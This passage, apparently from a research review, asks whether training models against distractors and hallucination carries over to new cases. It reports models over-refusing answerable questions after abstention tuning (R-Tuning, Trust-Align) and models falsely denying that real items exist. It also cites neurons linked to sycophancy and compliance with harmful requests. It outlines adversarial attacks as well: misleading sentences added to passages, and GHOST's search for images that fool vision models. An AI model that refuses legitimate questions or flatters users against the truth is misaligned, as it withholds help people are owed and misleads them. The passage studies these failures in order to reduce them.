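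4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that contradicts the true answer. The attack tries the survivors, up to five for each question, and keeps the one that does the most damage.

When a misleading sentence was added to the end of the paragraph, the average F1 score of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one. People who saw one added sentence lost only 3.4 points.

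Jia and Liang then tried training BiDAF, a reading model from 2016, against the attack. They ran the first three steps on every training paragraph and trained the model on the original and altered paragraphs together. For a second test, they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the list of fake answers, so that "Jeff Dean" became "Charles Babbage".

| Test | F1, trained on original paragraphs | F1, trained on original and altered paragraphs |
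|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Sentence moved, new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training on one attack raised the model's score by 35.6 points against that attack and by 4.9 against the altered one, so about a seventh of the protection carried over. The two attacks are practically the same to a human reader. Jia and Liang suggest that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. It had probably learned a slightly narrower rule, to distrust a last sentence that also contained one of the familiar fake answers. A model that ignored every last sentence would miss all the genuine answers found there, but this one lost less than a point on paragraphs without an attack.

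The second test changed two things at once, so it can't show which mattered more. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that a model trained on AddSent examples still did badly when the false sentence was somewhere other than the end, so position was at least one of the shortcuts. Training on sentences with varied positions and fake answers removed the accidental patterns the model had relied on and improved its scores on all the adversarial test sets, even though altered paragraphs made up only 20% of the training data. But all those sentences came from variants of AddSent, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle other kinds of misleading passages, such as one that contradicts the facts.

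### Passages that do not contain the answer

A shortcut can also be a sensible test that is too coarse. Many chatbots search a collection of documents and place the results in the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Sometimes none of the results contains the answer, and a model that must rely on them should then decline to answer. An earlier method taught models to do this by pairing questions with randomly chosen passages and training the model to reply "unanswerable".

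In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) applied this recipe to T5-XL, a language model with about three billion weights. They then asked ChatGPT to write two harder kinds of passage. For a question about which actor plays King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, one passage praised the performance without naming anybody. The other described Jack Gleeson, the correct answer, walking through Dublin and painting at home, but did not mention the role. The table shows how often the model abstained, which was always the right response.

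| Unanswerable examples in training | Random passage | Passage about the question | Passage mentioning the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| Random passages and SQuAD 2.0 | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

In the first training set, passages on the question's subject always contained the answer and random passages never did, so a model could decide whether to answer by checking only the subject. That rule works on random passages but fails almost completely on a passage about King Joffrey. T5-Large, a smaller model, behaved the same way, and its abstention rate fell from 98.3% to 0.8%.

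The rule doesn't fully explain the results, because it should have led the model to abstain on nearly all the passages that mention the answer in an unrelated context, and the model abstained on only 68.1% of them. Abdumalikov and colleagues suspect that the model's memory of the correct answer interferes. In a related test, ChatGPT wrote passages that discussed the question and then mentioned the answer without connecting the two. T5-XL copied the answer in 70.7% of cases. When a wrong name replaced the answer in the same passages, T5-XL copied that name in 60.2% of cases.

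The second row of the table adds unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the collection. Crowdworkers wrote those questions to fit a particular paragraph, so a model can no longer identify them as unanswerable by their subject alone. The improvement is large, but both harder tests contain only unanswerable questions, and Abdumalikov and colleagues do not report how often the retrained model still answered answerable ones.

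SQuAD 2.0 may also fail to teach a general skill. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, fine-tuned three models on SQuAD with and without the unanswerable questions. Models trained with those questions at first seemed no more resistant to attacks. They did have some hidden resistance that the researchers could turn into better scores, and it extended to other question datasets. But a new attack also showed that the models had learned to use accidental patterns in SQuAD 2.0 as shortcuts.

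### Whether hard examples cover easy ones

These results suggest training on hard examples, on the theory that they also prepare a model for easy ones, but not the reverse. If the question is who played King Joffrey, a random passage differs from a useful one in two ways, because it is off the subject and lacks the answer. A passage about Joffrey that never names the actor differs only in lacking the answer. A model trained on random passages can use either difference, but a model trained on passages like the one about Joffrey has to detect that the answer is missing. That should also work on random passages, which lack the answer too.

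Abdumalikov and colleagues did not quite test this, because they added the hard examples to the random ones. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) came closer. Its researchers told a model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if a passage doesn't answer the question, and measured how distracting the passage is by the probability that the model replies with something else. They collected candidate passages with several search methods and had another model write more, including some that mention a wrong answer only to deny it. Adding a highly distracting passage to the correct one lowered the accuracy of seven models by 6 to 11 points.

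They then fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions, each with five passages. One training set used the top search results and another used the most distracting passages available. The table shows accuracy on new questions from the same source.

| Trained on | 3B model, search results | 3B model, hard passages | 8B model, search results | 8B model, hard passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 44.2% | 30.9% | 48.2% | 31.0% |
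| Search results | 50.4% | 31.3% | 54.9% | 39.1% |
| Hard passages | 46.7% | 39.2% | 51.8% | 47.6% |

The smaller model's results fit the theory fairly well. Training on search results improved its performance on hard passages by only 0.4 of a possible 8.3 points. Training on hard passages improved its performance on search results by 2.5 of a possible 6.2 points, a larger share but still less than half. For the larger model, about half the benefit carried over in each direction, so the asymmetry disappears.

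Other comparisons in the paper are just as uneven. Hard training raised the larger model's accuracy by only 0.1 points on passages that a second program had re-ranked for relevance, whereas training on such passages raised it by 5.2. On TriviaQA, a different set of questions, the smaller model did better with ordinary search results after hard training (79.9%) than after training on search results (77.8%). The training sets differed in more than difficulty. Half the prompts in the hard set contained no relevant passage, so hard training also taught the models to rely on what they remembered.

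Arithmetic allows tighter control. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the GSM-DC benchmark, in which a program draws a network of quantities and turns it into a word problem. In a short problem, the Arts Campus might have three supermarkets of one brand, and the Science Park one more market than that, of another brand. The task is to find how many markets the Science Park has. Distractors are extra statements of the same form about quantities the solution doesn't need. A two-step problem gets up to two distractors in the light setting, three or four in the medium setting, and at least five in the hard setting.

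Researchers trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

| Distractors in training | Tested without distractors | Tested with distractors (average of three levels) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% | 46.0 points |
| Light | 67.3% | 64.8% | 2.5 points |
| Medium | 69.4% | 65.8% | 3.6 points |
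| Hard | 82.3% | 78.0% | 4.4 points |
| All three levels | 78.1% | 73.2% | 4.9 points |

Yang and colleagues conclude that hard distractors make the best training, and the model trained on them scored highest at every level. On tests with light distractors, for example, it reached 78.4%, against 67.2% for the model trained on light distractors. However, it also led by 15 points when there were no distractors to resist.

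The last column, however, suggests that training with light distractors removed nearly all the damage that distractors do. Even on the hard tests alone, the light-trained model scored only 6.8 points below its score without distractors, and the hard-trained model scored 6.0 points below its own. Resistance carried over almost completely from light to hard distractors, and most of the hard-trained model's advantage was in solving problems generally. It isn't clear why it had that advantage. Light problems with 11 or more steps had no distractors, so the light training set was partly clean, yet the model trained on it did much worse on clean problems than the one trained without distractors.

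The levels in GSM-DC also differ in the number of distractors, not the kind, so moving from light to hard is more like raising an ℓ∞ limit than switching from noise to rotation. The kind of distractor does matter in arithmetic. *DAGGER* (2026) added three kinds of irrelevant statement to maths problems and found that quantities belonging to a related person or object did the most harm, with error rates from 46% to 94% depending on the model.

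The experiments support the theory most strongly when hard examples remove a specific shortcut, as SQuAD 2.0 did with relying on the subject of the passage. The support is much weaker when the examples are "hard" only because they are more numerous or more damaging.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The training method may matter as much as the examples. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on NoisyBench, which adds distractors to eleven existing tests of question answering, reasoning, tool use, and unwanted behaviour such as social bias. The distractors are random documents, random chat histories, and "hard negatives", which resemble the question but contain nothing useful.

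They tried a prompt designed to help models find information in long documents, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They also tried adding a second reward for copying or paraphrasing the helpful part of the prompt into a marked space, where another model checked it. The scores below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model with 30 billion weights.

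| Method | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 49.4 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 45.6 | 48.6 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32.1 | 34.6 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward | 46.2 | 50.3 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, both rewards | 47.6 | 50.5 | 44.4 |

Prompting made little difference. Supervised fine-tuning made performance much worse, even though the training data contained all three kinds of distractor. Lee and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new material. That seems plausible, because the model's score on competition maths problems with random documents dropped from 60.1 to 38.4. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained more from reinforcement learning. Its score on hard negatives rose from 24.6 to 31.5 with the answer reward and to 33.4 with both rewards.

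A model can earn the answer reward by recalling a fact or guessing, without telling the useful text from the distractor. The second reward, for finding the useful text, reduces the incentive to take these shortcuts. But the method needs training prompts in which somebody has already identified the useful text, and the gains for the larger model were modest.

These results do not measure transfer to a new kind of distractor. Lee and colleagues took their training and test passages from different sources, but both sets contained the same three kinds of distractor, so the model had already trained on hard negatives when it succeeded on them.

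In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024), supervised fine-tuning on questions accompanied by a wide range of retrieved passages helped models cope with hard negatives. As the number of passages in the prompt grew, their accuracy generally fell less than the original chat model's. In most cases, this training also worked better than fine-tuning on similar questions without passages, so the benefit didn't come only from practice at answering questions. Lee and colleagues' result therefore doesn't rule out supervised fine-tuning in general. They started from models that had already learned to reason at length, so there may have been more for fine-tuning to damage.

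### Larger and newer models

The clearest demonstrations of shortcuts use models very different from today's. BiDAF learned its task only from SQuAD paragraphs, and T5-XL learned to produce either a short answer or the word "unanswerable". Current models first learn from far more text, can follow an instruction to ignore irrelevant material, and often reason before answering. These differences make them less likely to learn crude rules such as "distrust the last sentence", but also make transfer harder to measure. As Yang and colleagues point out, nobody outside the companies that build these models knows what was in their training data, so a model's apparent resistance to a new distractor may be due to similar examples in that data.

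Size and general ability have not removed the problem. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 five-step problems, the share with every step correct fell from 26% with one distractor to 2% with fifteen, although final answers held up better. Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% to 19%. On NoisyBench, Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 9.0% of its average score to random documents, 19.6% to random chats and 38.3% to hard negatives. (The benchmark uses a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to a model's worst results.)

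*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) replaced random passages in a long prompt with passages on the question's subject, called hard distractors, and measured how performance fell as more were added. Much of the total drop came with the first 10% of hard distractors. A search system that removes half of them may therefore help very little, which is one reason to want the model itself to resist them.

Training on matching examples still works at a larger scale. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents reduced an 80-billion-weight model's scores on factual questions by 30–40%, even after training had improved its results on standard tests with long prompts. Adding question-and-answer examples with irrelevant context to the training data cut the loss to 10%.

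The most recent commercial models in these experiments look much more robust, at least on average. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by no more than 2.1. These averages combine gains on some questions with losses on others. On the tenth of questions where the filler did the most harm, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points, depending on the benchmark, and Mistral-Large-3's fell by as much as 53. Meaningless filler is also a milder test than a passage that resembles the question.

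The questions affected were hard to predict. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the changes did not correlate between models. Even within GPT-5.4, the changes caused by ten tokens of filler barely correlated (0.08) with those caused by 10,000. A developer who trained on the questions that GPT-5.4 got wrong after a short filler would miss most of those it gets wrong after a long one.

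Reasoning before answering helps models resist distractors. Asking GPT-4.1 to work step by step reduced the loss on its worst-hit tenth of MMLU-Pro questions from 19.7 points to 6.4. *DAGGER* also found that reasoning models resisted distractors better, though their answers were longer. Lee and colleagues report the opposite trend, with accuracy falling as reasoning grows longer, but distractors close to the question could both lengthen the reasoning and cause the errors.

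Ordinary fine-tuning, however, can make a model more sensitive to filler. Zhang and colleagues followed OLMo-3, an open model, through its stages of training and found that supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation both increased this sensitivity. Gemma 4 12B answered 78.5% of questions correctly with fine-tuning and 58.5% without it. But on the fine-tuned version's worst-affected tenth of questions, irrelevant text caused a drop of 40.7 points, compared with 24.5 for the version without fine-tuning.

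## Whether tuning against one kind of hallucination reduces the others

If ordinary fine-tuning can leave a model more easily distracted, fine-tuning against hallucination may also have side effects. This is hard to check, partly because "hallucination" covers at least four different failures.

| Failure | Example | What the model has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lacking a fact | Asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, the model answers "New York" (it was Miami) | Its own memory |
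| Contradicting a given text | A leaflet says that a museum closes at 5 p.m., and the model's summary says 6 p.m. | The supplied text |
| Accepting a false premise | Asked how long a Leogoteo lives in the wild, the model gives a lifespan, though there is no such animal | The question |
| Describing an absent object | Shown a banana on a plate, the model mentions a knife beside it | The picture |

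Training a model to claim only what the evidence supports may not prevent all four kinds of hallucination, because the evidence is in a different place for each. A model could learn to inspect pictures carefully without getting better at judging its own memory. The right replies also differ, as they do for other kinds of misleading input.

### How fine-tuning can teach guessing

Fine-tuning itself may cause some hallucination. Suppose a training set contains the question about Willenborg with the answer "Miami". If the model has already stored this fact, the example teaches it little more than how to phrase the reply. Otherwise, training still has to make "Miami" more probable, either by storing this one fact or by making the model more likely to name a plausible American city whenever somebody asks about a birthplace. Every other unfamiliar birthplace in the training set strengthens this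 second tendency, which then produces "New York" for the next unfamiliar name. And if all the training examples end in a confident answer, the model gets no example of admitting ignorance.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, blame hallucination on this mismatch between what a model knows and what its fine-tuning data trains it to state. To address it, they label the training questions according to what the model knows.

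1. Put every training question to the model before fine-tuning, and compare its answers with the correct ones.
2. Sort the questions into a "certain" set, which the model got right, and an "uncertain" set, which it got wrong.
3. Write the training examples. Each contains the question, the correct answer, and a follow-up asking whether the model is sure. The example ends with "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
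4. Fine-tune the model, computing the loss only on the answer and the statement of certainty.

The labels apply only to the model they were made for, since a question that a small model gets wrong may be easy for a larger one. They are also imperfect, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge. One variant asks the model each question ten times instead of once and labels the half of the questions with the least consistent answers as uncertain.

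The main method keeps the correct answer even when the model didn't know it, and adds "I am unsure". It therefore still trains the model on unfamiliar facts, and relies on the added phrase to limit the harm. A second version replaces the unknown answer with a phrase such as "The answer is unknown", which removes the unfamiliar facts and makes the model abstain outright.

### Why a high refusal rate is not enough

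Zhang and colleagues then tested their models on questions that a model should refuse to answer. FalseQA contains questions that contradict common sense, such as why mice can catch cats, and NEC contains questions about invented things, such as the Leogoteo. The training data covered ordinary facts, exam questions and checking claims against evidence, so these tests measure something close to transfer from missing facts to false premises. The table shows how often each model refused. Zhang and colleagues told the comparison models in the prompt that they could refuse.

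| Model | Test | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | FalseQA | 10.0% | 2.1% | 87.3% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | NEC | 7.3% | 1.0% | 95.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | FalseQA | 8.9% | 18.4% | 96.6% |
| LLaMA-7B | NEC | 2.0% | 20.6% | 99.2% |
| LLaMA-13B | FalseQA | 24.1% | 6.0% | 95.9% |
| LLaMA-13B | NEC | 4.8% | 2.4% | 98.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made two of the three models less likely to refuse, which fits the account of learned guessing, but it made LLaMA-7B more likely to refuse. R-Tuning had a far larger effect on all three.

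Every question in these tests is unanswerable, however, so a model could score well by refusing everything, without recognising any false premises. Zhang and colleagues also report refusal rates on sound questions for the second version of their method. On ParaRel, a collection of simple factual questions, LLaMA-13B refused 56% of questions in the subject areas it had trained on and 70% in new ones. On FalseQA, the same version refused 99%. The model does seem to refuse questions with false premises more often than sound ones, but the difference is much smaller than the 99% alone suggests.

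It matters which questions the tuned model refuses. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-13B correctly answered 41.5% of the ParaRel questions in familiar subject areas. The tuned model attempted only 44% of the questions, and the original model scored 78.5% on that subset. The tuned model therefore still attempted about 83% of the questions the original could answer, while refusing more than half of the total. In new subject areas, it attempted only about 60% of the questions the original could answer. The model had learned something about the limits of its knowledge, and part of that carried over to new subjects.

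There is no such calculation for false premises, and it would need a different test. The test could pair the question about the Leogoteo with one about an obscure but real animal. A model that refuses both may only be reacting to an unfamiliar word.

Zhang and colleagues describe refusal as a "meta-skill" that improves with training on several tasks, but their measurements of confidence give this mixed support. They used average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are also its correct ones. In new subject areas, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. On ParaRel, LLaMA-13B improved from 64.1 to 77.3, while LLaMA-7B got worse, from 78.1 to 74.6.

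### What abstention costs

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests abstention on both answerable and unanswerable questions. The questions come from dated pages of a wiki about the video game Minecraft. The 300 unanswerable questions concern features that the wiki documented only after 31 March 2025, and the 700 answerable ones draw on earlier pages. In the main test, a search system gives the model five passages from the earlier pages, and the model may also use its own memory.

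They included three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. Two come from Trust-Align, which uses preference training to make a model answer only from the supplied documents. The third comes from Abstain-R1, a 2026 method that uses reinforcement learning to make a model reply "I don't know" and state what information is missing. All three started from Qwen2.5 models with about three or seven billion weights.

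| Model | Abstained when unanswerable | Attempted when answerable | Answer accuracy | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% | 33 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% | 33 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% | 53 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% | 32 |

The last column is a rough measure of discrimination: the abstention rate on unanswerable questions minus the abstention rate on answerable ones. A model that abstains at random scores 0, however often it does so, and a perfect one scores 100. (The two "about" figures follow from each starting model's accuracy on all answerable questions and on the ones it attempted.)

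By this measure, Trust-Align made the smaller model much more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of question apart, and made the larger model worse at it. The questions Trust-Align 3B wrongly declined weren't especially hard. The untuned model scored 43.2% on them, against 49.1% on all the answerable questions. On the questions it did attempt, Trust-Align 3B was right 52.2% of the time, hardly better than the untuned model's 50.3%.

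Abstain-R1 did much better, but a good part of its improvement came from its prompt template rather than fine-tuning. When Thakur and colleagues gave that template to the untuned 3B model, it abstained on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. That is a separation of about 52, so the template accounts for about 19 of the 28 points gained.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves models along the trade-off between abstaining and attempting to answer, without improving it. They compare the tuned models with the best of 40 other configurations, many of them using much larger models. Compared with its own starting model under the same template, however, Abstain-R1 gained 12 points of correct abstention and lost fewer than 3 points of attempts, which looks like a modest real improvement.

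The test was also outside the conditions for which each method was designed. Trust-Align teaches a model to abstain whenever the documents don't contain the answer, and the search missed the right passage for 9% of the answerable questions. Abstaining on those would be correct by Trust-Align's own standard, but they could explain only a small part of the 56% that the 3B model declined. Abstain-R1 trained without any documents. These mismatches make the results unfair as a verdict on the methods, but they also make them a useful test of transfer, since neither form of abstention training fully prepared a model for a neighbouring case. (The T5-XL model that abstained on irrelevant passages but not on relevant ones without an answer had the opposite problem of abstaining too little.)

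### When doubting a premise is itself a mistake

Training a model to reject false premises could even make it worse at admitting that it lacks a fact. One DeclineCraft question asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no page on this item before the cut-off. Gemma 4 31B replied that the supplied text didn't contain the answer, while Qwen3 32B replied that the item didn't exist in the game and so would provide 0 points.

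The model had no grounds for that denial. An item missing from old documents may be imaginary, like the Leogoteo, or merely new. A careful reader would deny that the first exists and suspend judgement on the second, but to a model both may just be unfamiliar names. A benchmark that rewards any refusal gives denial and suspended judgement the same credit, so DeclineCraft scores an unsupported denial as a failure.

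Reasoning before answering made such denials more common. Thakur and colleagues tested 13 models without documents, with reasoning on and off. Turning it on changed 372 abstentions to denials and only 51 denials to abstentions. Nobody has tested whether fine-tuning on false premises has the same effect, but it seems likely to if the training set contains invented things and no new real ones.

Models without abstention training also differ widely in how often they abstain. In the main DeclineCraft test, the rate of correct abstention ranged from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off. Larger models answered more accurately, but Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's abstention rate and its size or release date.

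Another way to measure caution is to count how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. A model with a lower guessing rate can still give more false answers. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and guesses on half of the rest gives 10 false answers, while one that gets 40 right and guesses on a fifth of the rest gives 12. A guessing rate, like a refusal rate, therefore means little without the model's accuracy.

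### Two ways to see something that isn't there

Even a single kind of hallucination, describing an absent object, takes two forms in models that read images. A model may mention the object in a free description, or it may answer "yes" when asked whether the object is there. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a model making the second error without the first. LLaVA-v1.5, an open model, did not mention a traffic light when it described a photograph of a man hanging clothes on the back of a moving car. When asked whether the picture contained one, it said yes and placed the man near it.

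THRONE measures the first form. It prompts a model to describe each of 5,000 photographs in detail, then uses three small language models to judge whether the description implies that each of 80 kinds of object is present. Each judge answers three wordings of the question, and a verdict counts only if all nine answers agree. The score combines the share of described objects that are really in the photograph with the share of real objects that the description includes, giving more weight to the first. POPE, an older benchmark, measures the second form with yes-or-no questions about particular objects.

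Across the 11 models that Kaul and colleagues compared, the rank correlation between POPE and THRONE scores was 0.2, on a scale where −1 means opposite orders and 1 means the same order. It rose to 0.4 when they extended POPE to every photograph and kind of object. Both correlations are weak, so a model's rank on one test is a poor predictor of its rank on the other. But both are positive, so the results show no general tendency for one form of hallucination to rise as the other falls, and they don't quite support the paper's statement that the two are "often anti-correlated".

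The anti-correlation is clearer between successive versions of a model. In the study's three such pairs, the newer versions generally did better on POPE, but all three did worse on THRONE. Two dropped by less than one point, while LLaVA fell from 76.5 to 66.8 on THRONE as it improved from 73.0 to 86.1 on POPE.

A bias toward answering yes may explain much of this. The older LLaVA answered yes to 98.4% of POPE's questions about objects that were present, but only 58.0% of its yes answers were correct. Training that reduces this bias would raise the POPE score without changing which objects the model mentions unprompted. The newer version also had a different language model and training data, so the rise on POPE and the fall on THRONE may have different causes.

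Reducing one form of hallucination does not have to worsen the other. Kaul and colleagues added a task to LLaVA's training in which the model lists objects and says where each one is or that it is absent. Many of the absent objects were ones that often appear alongside those in the picture, since models are especially prone to invent these. With the larger of two sets of labels, the newer LLaVA's THRONE score rose from 66.8 to 84.1 and its POPE score from 86.1 to 86.7. The model also made such a list before answering at test time, so the gains reflect the training and this extra step combined.

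### Training that did carry over

*FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of broad improvement. The paper starts from a weakness in answering detailed questions. InternVL-3.5-14B, a recent open model, correctly answered no about 80% of the time when a question mentioned one absent object. Its accuracy fell to about 20% when questions included several details and one was wrong.

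To train against this, they took long captions of photographs and had a language model extract true phrases, such as "car with yellow bumper", and alter one detail in each, giving "car with chrome bumper". They turned every phrase into a question with a good and a bad reply, then used direct preference optimisation to teach the model to prefer the good one. The questions about true phrases require a yes, so a model can't succeed by rejecting everything. The benchmark also prevents this by pairing each false question with a true one and giving credit only if the model gets both right.

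The table shows results on five of the eight other hallucination benchmarks in the study, before and after training. DASH and POPE test whether a model correctly identifies the presence of objects, and CRPE tests relations between them. HaloQuest and MMHal-Bench require free-form answers. The MMHal-Bench figure is the hallucination rate, so lower is better. The last row shows RLAIF-V, an earlier preference method that corrects errors in a model's replies but doesn't train on false questions of this kind.

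| Model and training | DASH | POPE | CRPE | HaloQuest | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, FINER-Tuning | 58.0 → 57.4 | 88.2 → 88.8 | 56.5 → 56.0 | 44.2 → 63.5 | 43 → 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, FINER-Tuning | 74.6 → 76.6 | 86.4 → 87.2 | 69.9 → 70.7 | 74.8 → 80.8 | 18 → 15 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, FINER-Tuning | 68.3 → 74.5 | 88.6 → 89.4 | 67.7 → 68.0 | 62.4 → 73.5 | 19 → 14 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B, FINER-Tuning | 55.8 → 61.3 | 89.5 → 90.2 | 67.2 → 69.0 | 65.0 → 71.0 | 11 → 10 |
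| OmniLMM-12B, RLAIF-V | 79.0 → 76.3 | 88.0 → 87.7 | 51.7 → 52.2 | 39.9 → 62.4 | 34 → 29 |

FINER-Tuning improved nearly everything, except for two drops of about half a point for the oldest model. It also didn't make the models refuse too much. On six tests of general ability, such as reading charts and text in pictures, the average rose slightly for all four models. RLAIF-V shows the more familiar pattern of large gains on open-ended answers and small losses on questions about whether an object is present.

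How far this counts as transfer depends on how much the tests differed from the training data. The content was mostly new, since Xiao and colleagues deliberately left out of training the two main sources of photographs for their own benchmark, one of which also supplies POPE. But the kinds of question were often familiar. The questions in POPE and DASH are simpler versions of those in the training data. HaloQuest, where the gains were largest, includes questions with false premises, as did the training data. MMHal-Bench is probably the most different, with eight types of question and free-form answers, but it is small and the gains there were between 1 and 5 points.

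A second experiment separates the kinds of question more cleanly. Xiao and colleagues trained copies of InternVL-3.5-8B on one kind at a time, each time on 160,000 examples. Three kinds describe several objects, several attributes of an object, or several relations between objects. The fourth asks a "what" question with a false detail, such as what is standing on the red rock when the rock is grey. The resulting transfer table shows how training on each kind affects performance on the others.

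| Trained on | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74.2 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 25.5 |
| Objects | **78.8** | 76.4 | 54.2 | 28.7 |
| Attributes | 71.3 | **76.7** | 56.8 | 26.5 |
| Relations | 69.2 | 73.0 | **66.7** | 24.1 |
| "What" questions | 75.9 | 75.3 | 55.0 | **46.5** |
| All four | 76.5 | 78.3 | 64.1 | 36.1 |

Of the twelve pairings that trained on one kind of hallucination and tested on another, nine improved and three got worse. Training on objects helped with attributes almost as much as training on attributes directly. But training on any of the first three kinds helped little with "what" questions, where the best of them gained 3.2 points and direct training gained 21.0. A "what" question takes its details for granted, so the model has to notice the error unprompted, whereas in the other three kinds the model is asked whether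 the details are right. Training on "what" questions did help with the other three kinds, giving about 30% to 70% of the benefit of direct training. That fits the idea that training on harder examples also helps with easier ones when the harder examples remove a cue the model could otherwise rely on.

The training method mattered at least as much as the questions. When Xiao and colleagues used the same data for supervised fine-tuning, the score on objects fell from 74.2 to 37.5. Supervised fine-tuning on false questions alone reduced accuracy on a corrected version of POPE from 91.5% to 69.1%, while preference training on the same questions raised it to 93.1%.

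*GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) changes the pictures instead of the questions. It starts from a photograph without a certain object and makes a small change to the photograph's embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the picture. It searches for a change that makes the model answer that the object is present, while keeping the embedding close to the original and away from embeddings of the object's name. An image generator turns the result into a new picture, in which a banana's stem might look a little like the edge of a knife, for example. An object detector then rejects any picture in which the object has really appeared. Against Qwen2.5-VL, the search succeeded for 2,816 of 9,423 photographs, and those pictures also caused the same error in GPT-4o 66.5% of the time.

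They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, in what they call a "small toy setup", on generated pictures with and without the objects. Both sets were generated so that the model couldn't just say no to anything that looked artificial. The POPE score rose from 88.7 to 93.2, and the share of free descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 3.8% to 2.9%. So one kind of training reduced both forms of hallucination that THRONE distinguishes, at least for one model.

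The second result is weaker. It uses CHAIR, an older benchmark that looks for object names in a description, and Kaul and colleagues point out that a model can get a perfect CHAIR score by saying almost nothing. The tuned model's captioning score fell slightly, from 72.8 to 71.5, so its descriptions may have become a little less informative. POPE, CHAIR and the photographs that GHOST altered also all come from COCO, a widely used collection, so the content was less new than in the FINER experiments. People who checked the pictures made for Qwen2.5-VL said the object was absent in 86.3% of their responses, so some training labels may have been wrong.

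Neither experiment tested whether a model that had learned to reject a false mention of a chrome bumper also became more honest about not knowing someone's birthplace. All the gains were on questions the model could answer by looking carefully at the picture.

### A tendency to comply

These failures, different as they are, may still have a common cause. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for one among a model's neurons, the small units whose activity passes information through the network. They asked each of six models trivia questions, repeating each question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the wrong answers from the right ones by the activity of as few neurons as possible, and it needed fewer than one neuron in a thousand.

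The classifiers also worked on other kinds of questions, though Gao and colleagues had chosen the neurons using only trivia. On biomedical questions, they detected hallucinations with 66% to 76% accuracy, where chance is 50%. On questions about invented things, the classifiers for five models scored between 72% and 97%, but the one for Llama-3.1-8B scored 43%, which is worse than chance. For Mistral-7B, randomly chosen neurons scored 81% on invented things, so part of that success is weak evidence that the selected neurons are special.

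To test whether the neurons affect behavior as well as predict it, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3 while the models were running. Raising it generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, abandon a correct answer when the user objected, and comply with harmful requests. Lowering it generally had the opposite effect. The researchers think the neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to give people what they seem to want even at the expense of truth or safety. The effect was uneven, and in Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, giving in to users rose and then fell as the activity increased.

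If this interpretation is right, training that weakened the tendency could reduce several kinds of hallucination at once, and perhaps sycophancy too. But the experiment adjusted the neurons directly, without fine-tuning, so it shows only that these behaviors can be changed through the same neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't appear to change those neurons much. They already predicted hallucinations in the models before instruction tuning, and in most models, tuning had changed them less than the average neuron. Their presence before tuning also limits how much of the problem fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can explain.

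A model that resists false passages may also ignore correct ones, so less compliance doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply suppressing the neurons isn't an adequate remedy, because the model also has to stay helpful.

### Detectors that learn one pattern

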